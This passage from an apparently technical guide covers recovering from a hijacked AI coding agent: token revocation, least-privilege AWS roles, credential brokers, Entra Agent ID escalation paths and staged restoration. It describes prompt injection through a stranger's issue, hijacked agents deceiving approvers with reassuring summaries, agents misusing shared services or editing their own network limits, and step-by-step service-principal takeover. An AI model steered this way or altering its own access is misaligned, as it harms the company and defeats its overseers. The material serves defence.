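The issuer doesn't take part in this, so it has no list of the tokens that agents have passed on. South calls revocation in such systems largely unsolved, because if a user withdraws the first agent's access, there is no clear way to immediately withdraw it from everyone further down the chain. The difficulty is mostly in getting the revocation to the services that check tokens. A narrowed Macaroon still contains the original identifier, so a service that has a record of the revocation can refuse every token derived from that identifier. But a service that checks tokens without contacting the issuer may not receive the revocation for hours. Token exchange through a central service makes revocation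 simpler but requires a request for each delegation.

South proposes limiting how many times someone can use a credential, in addition to how long it lasts, because an agent can do a great deal within a short lifetime. Liu and colleagues give a formula for the exposure that remains when revocation is slow. If an agent performs v operations per second, services rely on old information for up to L seconds, and a revocation takes d seconds to arrive, the agent can perform up to v(L + d) operations after someone revokes its access. With a limit of n uses, the number becomes:

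N ≤ min(n, v(L + d))

At two operations per second, a five-minute lifetime plus a one-minute delay would allow 720 operations. A limit of 50 uses would reduce that to 50.

A limit on a token's uses has to be enforced by counting them. If the limit is 50 and three services each keep their own count, a thief could use the token 150 times. A shared counter would prevent that, but the services would have to contact it for every operation, which gives up the main advantage of offline tokens. South doesn't say where the count should be kept. The limit also doesn't restrict the harm of each use, since a single call can delete a database. It suits the example company's upload job well, because that job should upload one build per run, but it would be hard to choose a sensible limit for an agent that explores a large codebase.

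### Security signals between providers

Providers could also tell each other when they revoke something. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines how one service, the transmitter, sends signed messages about security events to another, the receiver. The receiver sets up a stream and selects which types of event to receive. It can then collect messages periodically or have the transmitter send them as events occur.

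The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP-Spec* (2025) defines the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), a set of event types for use with the framework. The most relevant one here is "session revoked." A message of this type can name one session or describe several by their properties, so a company's sign-in service could use one message to report that all of a certain user's sessions on a certain device have ended.

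The standards are fairly mature. In 2025, the OpenID Foundation declared three specifications final and named Apple, IBM and Okta among the adopters. The foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025) reports that eight organizations took part in a test that October, but its results list eight products from seven companies: two from SGNL and one each from Google, IBM, Jamf, Okta, Omnissa and SailPoint.

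There is much less evidence of everyday use:

- The Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* page says that some of the largest cloud services use the framework, but it gives no figures in support.
- Google Workspace's receiver for these signals was in closed beta in September 2025, according to a notice reproduced in Devicebase's *Available in closed beta* (2025).
- A profile that specifies what products must support to work together was still a draft in July 2026. In September, the working group was making changes that would delay the final vote, as the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026) explains.
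- Support for agents is at an earlier stage. Olivier, writing for the Foundation in 2026, describes the working group as extending the standards toward uses that involve agents. Britive (2026) advertises support that already covers AI identities, but this is a vendor's press release.

Neither GitHub nor AWS was among the products in the October test. That doesn't prove they lack support, but the example company should plan to revoke access at each separately unless they document support. Even if a signal arrived, it would only indicate that a session had ended, and the receiver would still have to find and cancel the jobs the session had started.

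### What a team can do without these protocols

The example company can do a simpler version of this work by hand. It should start as soon as it has blocked new credentials:

1. **List the child tokens and agents.** Search AWS's activity log for sessions that the agent's sessions requested, and repeat the search for each new one, as with the credential inventory. Ask the operator of the outside scanning agent to do the same. The list should also include new SSH keys, connected applications and registered agents.
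2. **Stop whatever creates new work.** Disable the nightly job before emptying any queue, or it may fill the queue again. Check for other schedules, automatic retries and webhooks, which are addresses that a service calls when an event occurs.
3. **Cancel the queues.** Pause the programs that process them, save a copy of the waiting tasks, and remove those that trace back to the agent's run. A program may already have taken a task from the queue, so an empty queue isn't proof that the work has stopped.
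4. **Reconcile the side effects.** For each operation, ask the service that performed it whether it finished. The agent's transcript shows only what the agent requested and what it heard back.

The last step usually takes longest. It helps to record each operation as not started, in progress, finished or unknown, and to make someone responsible for each one that isn't settled. The team can cancel an operation that hasn't started. If one has finished, someone has to decide whether to reverse it, and the reversal is a new action that needs its own permission. A reversal may also be incomplete. For example, removing the agent's build from the download site doesn't remove it from computers that already have it.

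Zhou and Zhang (2026) warn in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that retrying an operation whose outcome is unknown can repeat it. If the company isn't sure whether a corrected package was published, it should check the registry before publishing again. Some services accept an idempotency key, a unique identifier sent with a request. If the same request arrives twice with the same key, the service performs it only once, so the company can retry safely.

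The company can also add a small check to software it controls. Suppose the upload job labels each build with the number of the agent run that produced it. After an incident in run 4812, the team sets the copying program to refuse builds from that run and any other run the team hasn't cleared. The agent must not be able to write the label or change the setting. The program also has to read the setting immediately before each copy. If it loaded the setting at 9:00, before the team changed it, it would still publish the build at noon.

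## Reissuing access with least privilege

Once the hijacked run and everything it started have stopped, the example company must decide whether to give its agent access again, and how much. It should treat any renewed access as a new grant, with permissions only for what the task needs. Turning the old access back on would be quicker, but it would also restore most of what made the incident possible.

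### Conditions for giving access back

Three conditions should hold before the agent gets any credential:

1. **The entry point is closed.** Deleting the malicious issue isn't enough, because anyone can open another. The company has to change the setting that let a stranger's issue start the agent, or make sure that runs which read strangers' text hold nothing worth stealing. It can then replay the issue in a copy of the pipeline that contains only fake credentials. If a fake credential gets out, the route is still open. If the agent refuses, that proves little, as Okta's tests showed.
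2. **The runtime comes from a known source.** Even on a new machine, a job loads a workflow file, packages and perhaps a cache, and the intruder could have changed any of them. The company should go back to a commit from before the earliest possible intrusion, delete the cache and reinstall packages at versions it has checked. It should also clear any notes the agent carries from one run to the next. Surapani and colleagues list a poisoned memory among the reasons to revoke an agent's authority.
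3. **Nothing the intruder created remains.** This covers keys, accounts, role assignments and changes to trust policies.

The third condition usually takes longest to check. On AWS, these commands produce most of the list:

```
aws iam get-account-authorization-details > iam-now.json
aws iam list-open-id-connect-providers
aws iam generate-credential-report
aws iam get-credential-report
```

The first saves every user, role and policy, the second lists the outside issuers that the account trusts, and the last two report each user's access keys. The team can find new users and roles by their creation dates, but not edits to existing ones. For example, a role keeps its original date if the intruder adds their own repository to its trust policy. The team therefore has to compare each policy's text with a copy from before the incident. The copies it saved at the start of the response aren't enough,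 because the intruder may already have made the change by then.

Responders need to run the same search on GitHub (SSH keys, webhooks, workflow files, collaborators) and at the package registry (tokens and maintainers). They will also find their own deny policies, which should stay in place until the company deletes the old roles.

### Working out what the task needs

1. List the actions the task needs and the resource for each. Someone who knows the task should do this before looking at the logs, so that old habits don't shape the list.
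2. Compare the list with the use that the logs recorded before the incident.
3. Remove permissions that nobody used and nobody can justify.
4. Separate reading from writing, and give them to different jobs where possible.

AWS can help with step 2. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation*, an administrator chooses a user or role and a period of up to 90 days, and the tool drafts a policy from the activity logged in that period. The administrator then has to fill in the draft's placeholders for resources. Replacing them all with wildcards would let the agent act on every bucket in the account.

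A draft like this can preserve access that the agent shouldn't have. The tool reviews all logged events, including requests that AWS denied, so a review period that covers the incident could add the intruder's failed attempts to the new policy. The period should end before the earliest possible intrusion, which may be weeks before the alert. Six of the example company's jobs shared the `build-agent` key, so a draft based on that user would combine the needs of all six. Even a clean log records only what the agent did, so if the agent listed every secret in the store at the start of each run, that would look like a requirement.

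The draft can also leave out access that the company needs:

- An action that someone performs once a year has only about a 25% chance of falling within a 90-day period.
- The tool doesn't identify individual actions in data events, such as reading or writing a file in a storage bucket. The example company's uploads would therefore be missing.
- The activity log doesn't track `iam:PassRole`, the permission to hand a role to an AWS service. A job that starts such a service will fail under the draft policy. An administrator who fixes this by allowing the job to pass any role may reopen an indirect route to broader permissions.

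For the example, the comparison might look like this:

| Action | Does the task need it? | In the draft from the logs? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the test database's password | Yes | Yes | Keep, for the agent's job |
| Read other secrets | No | Yes, from a debugging session | Remove |
| Upload a build | Yes | No, because it is a data event | Add, for the upload job only |
| Delete old builds | Twice a year | No | Leave to a person |
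| Create a role | No | Only if the period includes the intruder's attempts | Remove |

The test database needs separate treatment because AWS permissions control who can read its password, but not what someone can do after logging in. The company should create a database account that can only run read queries and store that account's password for the agent.

### The new roles

The agent's job gets a role called `agent-read`, with permission to read one secret:

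```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "secretsmanager:GetSecretValue",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:secretsmanager:us-east-1:444455556666:secret:test-db-read-AbCdEf"
  }]
}
```

The upload job, which doesn't run the agent, gets `build-upload`:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "s3:PutObject",
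    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-builds/web-app/*"
  }]
}
```

This role can write to one path in the bucket and can't read, list or delete anything. It can still overwrite an existing build, so the company should turn on versioning, which keeps the earlier copy. Each role's trust policy accepts tokens only from its own job.

Both roles have a maximum session of one hour, and the upload workflow requests only 15 minutes.

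The job that publishes releases runs in a GitHub environment that requires a reviewer, so it can't start or request an identity token until a person approves it. The reviewer should inspect the code changes and the finished package directly, because a hijacked agent can write a reassuring summary of either.

### Old and new access, with tests

| Access | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Secret store | Every secret | One password |
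| Test database | Reading and writing | Reading |
| Build bucket | The whole bucket, from any job | Uploads to `web-app/`, from the upload job |
| Repository | A developer's token, valid for months | The job's own token, with `main` protected |
| Package registry | A publishing token in every run | The release job, after approval |
| Model API | A key in an environment variable | A key held outside the agent's job |
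| Lifetime of cloud access | Until someone disables the key | At most one hour |

The company should test both what the new access allows and what it refuses. A plain script can make these attempts from each job, with no model involved:

| Attempt | Job | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the database password and query one row | Agent | Works |
| Push a new branch | Agent | Works |
| Add a row to the database | Agent | Refused |
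| Read another secret | Agent | Refused |
| Assume `build-upload` | Agent | Refused |
| Push to `main` or change a workflow file | Agent | Refused |
| Upload a file to `web-app/` | Upload | Works |
| Upload elsewhere in the bucket, or delete a build | Upload | Refused |
| Create an access key or edit a role | Both | Refused |
| Publish without approval | Release | Waits, and nothing appears in the registry |

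A refusal counts only if missing permissions caused it. A request to a misspelled bucket also fails, so the team should confirm that the same request works from an administrator's account. The attempts should use a dummy secret and a dummy build, in case an attempt succeeds. The script should run again after every policy change, since people often add a broad permission to get a broken job working and forget to remove it.

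These tests check one action at a time, so they can miss indirect routes. At Hugging Face, for example, a node credential that couldn't read secrets led to minted tokens that could. The team should also repeat the inventory procedure with the new credentials. The list should shrink from nine rows to four: the identity tokens that the agent's job can request, its repository token, the temporary credentials of `agent-read` and the read-only database password. Only the password should still work more than about an hour after the run. This assumes that no job with access to secrets runs code from the agent's branches before someone has reviewed it.

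### Credential brokers

The model API key is harder to replace, because the agent needs it throughout the run and many providers accept only a static key. A credential broker is a separate program that keeps such a key away from the agent by holding it and using it on the agent's behalf.

Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* explains why the separation is useful. The harness, the software that calls the model, often runs in the same container as the files the agent works on, so any code the agent executes runs next to the credentials. Anthropic's managed service runs the harness and the code in separate places. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* describes similar designs from Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain, though Infisical has a commercial interest in the approach.

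The most detailed description comes from Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, who compares three designs:

| Design | What the agent holds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The broker makes the call | A token that works only at the broker | Every call depends on the broker, which has to understand each service's format |
| The broker mints a short-lived token | A temporary credential for the service | The agent can copy and use the token until it expires |
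| The broker hands over the real secret and revokes it later | The long-lived secret | The secret stays active if the revocation fails |

Hartman recommends the second design where the service supports it, because the agent can then call the service directly. The example company's AWS roles already work in much the same way. For the model key, it would use the first:

1. The agent sends its request to the broker with an identity token and no key.
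2. The broker verifies the token, and checks that this job may call this model and has money left in its budget.
3. It adds the real key and forwards the request to the provider.
4. It returns the answer without the key.

An agent that never receives the key can't leak it into a transcript or send it to a stranger. But someone who steers the agent can still make any call the broker permits. In the METR theft, a broker would have prevented the attacker from taking the key, but they could probably have kept sending requests through it from the same machine. A spending limit of $500 a day in the broker would have helped more, because it would have capped the three-week loss at $10,500 instead of about $600,000.

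Brokers can also limit which actions an agent may take, but a permitted action can still be harmful. If the agent may post comments on GitHub, the broker can't easily distinguish a useful comment from one that contains stolen data. Hartman's proposal addresses this partly through human approval. Routine requests are approved automatically, unusual ones need a person's approval, and destructive or administrative actions require a stronger login check. An unusual request is denied by default if nobody answers it within five minutes.

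Each request includes the agent's reason for needing access. Hartman forbids the policy program from using that text to decide, but the person who approves unusual requests sees it, so a hijacked agent could still try to persuade them. Approvers also get used to clicking "approve." Hartman suggests limits on how many requests an agent can make, pauses after a series of approvals, and occasional harmless requests that look suspicious, to test whether the approver is paying attention.

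A broker is also a valuable target because it holds many keys. In March 2026, malicious versions of the package for LiteLLM, a gateway that routes requests to model providers and holds their keys, stole an estimated 300 GB or more of compressed credentials from the machines that ran them. Hartman cites the incident as a reason to use brokers, but it is at least as good a warning about them, because a gateway that holds everyone's keys is very close to the first design in the table. Hartman's answer is to separate the program that approves requests from the one that holds secrets, so that an intruder in the first doesn't get the secrets.

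The agent also must not be able to bypass the broker, so the network should block its direct route to the service, and the company should check the service's logs for calls the broker didn't make. Hartman's document is an individual proposal that no standards body has endorsed, and it was due to expire on September 30, 2026. It describes a design but doesn't report any tests of it. For a company with a single agent, a small proxy for the model key is probably enough.

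### Who can add credentials to an agent

The new permissions don't help much if somebody can add another key to the agent's identity without anyone noticing. A flaw in Microsoft Entra, which Microsoft finished fixing on April 9, 2026, shows how this can happen.

Entra has special identities for AI agents, built on service principals, which are its ordinary accounts for software. Microsoft created a role called Agent ID Administrator for the people who manage these agents. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* reports that someone with this role could take over software accounts that had nothing to do with agents:

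1. They made themselves an owner of the account.
2. As its owner, they added a new secret.
3. They signed in with that secret and got all the account's permissions.

In a demonstration, Silverfort took over an account with the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in Entra. Silverfort attributes this to Microsoft's check on who could change owners, which apparently didn't distinguish agent identities from other service principals.

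Silverfort found the flaw on February 24 and reported it on March 1, and Microsoft confirmed the behavior on March 26. Silverfort sells identity security, but Microsoft fixed the flaw and paid a reward, which supports the finding. About 99% of the customer environments Silverfort examined had at least one privileged service principal to take over, although few had assigned the new role to anyone. Microsoft's reference page labels the role as privileged, but the administration screen didn't show that label when Silverfort looked, so some administrators may have granted the role too casually.

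Microsoft's fix blocks new takeovers, but Silverfort doesn't say that the fix removed owners or secrets that someone had already added. A company that assigned the role before April 9 should check for both.

The role's intended powers are also broad. Entra keeps the credentials for a group of agents on a shared template called a blueprint. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) describes roughly 460 tests of who could change what, and reports results from after the fix. Blueprint owners, Agent ID Administrators and AI Administrators could add credentials to a blueprint. Anyone who holds a secret added this way may be able to act as every agent under that blueprint. In one test, a blueprint owner added a secret, signed in as one of the blueprint's agents, and used that agent's permissions to make their own account a Global Administrator.

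Microsoft's instructions allow an Agent ID Developer to add federated credentials but require the Agent ID Administrator role for adding a secret or certificate. But whoever creates a blueprint automatically becomes its owner, and Compass Security found that owners could add secrets, so the stricter rule may not apply to developers who create their own agents.

Microsoft also blocks agents from holding many powerful roles, but its list of permitted roles includes AI Administrator. If that role works for an agent as it did in Compass Security's tests, a hijacked agent with it could add credentials to other agents. The blocks on individual permissions have gaps too. Compass Security tried to give an agent 1,041 permissions and succeeded with 944, including six that it considers dangerous. For example, Entra refused `Application.ReadWrite.All` but accepted `Application.ReadUpdate.All`, which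 also lets an agent add credentials to an application.

A company that uses Entra should keep the list of owners and administrators short and set an alert for every new owner or credential. It should also check an agent's permissions in more than one place, because Compass Security found that permissions inherited from a blueprint don't appear on the agent's own record. The example company needs similar alerts on AWS and GitHub for new access keys, edited trust policies and new SSH keys.

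### OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's plan of action, published in August 2026 as part of its incident report, deals mostly with what its agents can reach over the network and includes little about individual credentials. OpenAI assumes that an attacker may take over any single workload, service or machine, so the protection of everything else should not depend on a single barrier.

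The main changes to access are:

- Research clusters can connect only to a tightly controlled set of approved outside addresses.
- High-risk workloads can't reach the internet, either directly or through another system. They can get cached copies of web material from a dedicated service if their work requires it.
- Technical controls are meant to prevent workloads and compromised services from changing their own network limits.
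- Untrusted code from models runs in virtual machines, with one set of network controls around each sandbox and an independent set around the cluster.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services these workloads still use.

The last change addresses the most obvious weakness, the shared package server that the agents had misused. OpenAI also says it is setting a common standard for monitoring changes to identities and permissions. Much of this work was still in progress when OpenAI published the plan, and the plan doesn't include an outside test of the new controls.

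The example company can adopt the rule about network limits with little effort. An agent shouldn't be able to edit anything that defines its own access, including its workflow file, roles, trust policies and list of permitted addresses. Its network rules should allow only the services its task requires, such as GitHub, AWS, the test database and the broker. These rules won't stop an agent from sending data through a permitted service, so the company must still review what the agent posts to GitHub.

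### Returning in stages

The four states proposed by Surapani and colleagues give the company a way to record where the agent stands:

| State | What it means | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | The company has recorded the agent's owner, purpose and permitted tools, but it can't work yet | The new roles exist, and their trust policies refuse everyone |
| Active | The agent can get credentials for approved work | The trust policies accept its jobs |
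| Suspended | The agent can't get credentials, but its settings and records remain | The trust policies refuse again, and the team has revoked open sessions |
| Retired | The agent won't return, and the company keeps its audit records | The roles are gone, and the logs remain |

The hijacked agent is suspended. The company should save the records, delete the agent's old role, `agent-run`, and register the agent again with the new roles. The new roles have different names so that no one confuses their log entries with the old role's.

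The states don't include a trial period, so the company has to create one by adding permissions gradually while the agent is active:

1. The test script runs in the new jobs without the agent.
2. The agent works on tasks that employees start, with read access only, and a person applies its changes.
3. The agent can push branches, which a person reviews.
4. The upload job starts accepting builds that include the agent's changes.
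5. The agent reads issues from outsiders again, if the company still wants that.

The number of runs in each stage is a better measure than the number of days. By the same calculation as for a deleted Google key, 59 clean runs in a row are reasonable evidence that the agent attempts something outside its task in fewer than 5% of runs, provided the team would notice an attempt and later runs are similar. The fifth stage differs from the others because strangers can then try to steer the agent, so clean runs from earlier stages are weak evidence of how the agent will behave in it. The company should test that stage with its own malicious issues before opening it to the public.

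Approval should also lapse when the agent changes. Surapani and colleagues recommend a new review when someone adds a tool, a tool's description changes or the agent can delegate work to another agent. Any of these can expand what the agent can do, even if nobody edits its code. They also list a changed model or prompt as a possible reason for revocation. For the example company, this could mean repeating the test script and the third stage after a model upgrade.

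More people should be able to suspend the agent than to restore it. Microsoft Entra has a similar division between an agent's sponsor, who is responsible for its purpose, and its owner, who manages it technically. Sponsors can disable an agent, but Microsoft's page is inconsistent about whether they can re-enable one, so a company should test this before relying on it. OpenAI's plan will specify who can pause work after an incident and who approves its restoration. Under the plan, if OpenAI's staff receive an alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

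Making the process too slow is risky. Surapani and colleagues warn that heavy controls lead people to run agents the company doesn't know about, and recommend making the approved route the easier one. A developer who has to wait two weeks for one more read permission may give the agent their own access token instead, and that token won't be on anyone's list of credentials to replace when the next incident happens.
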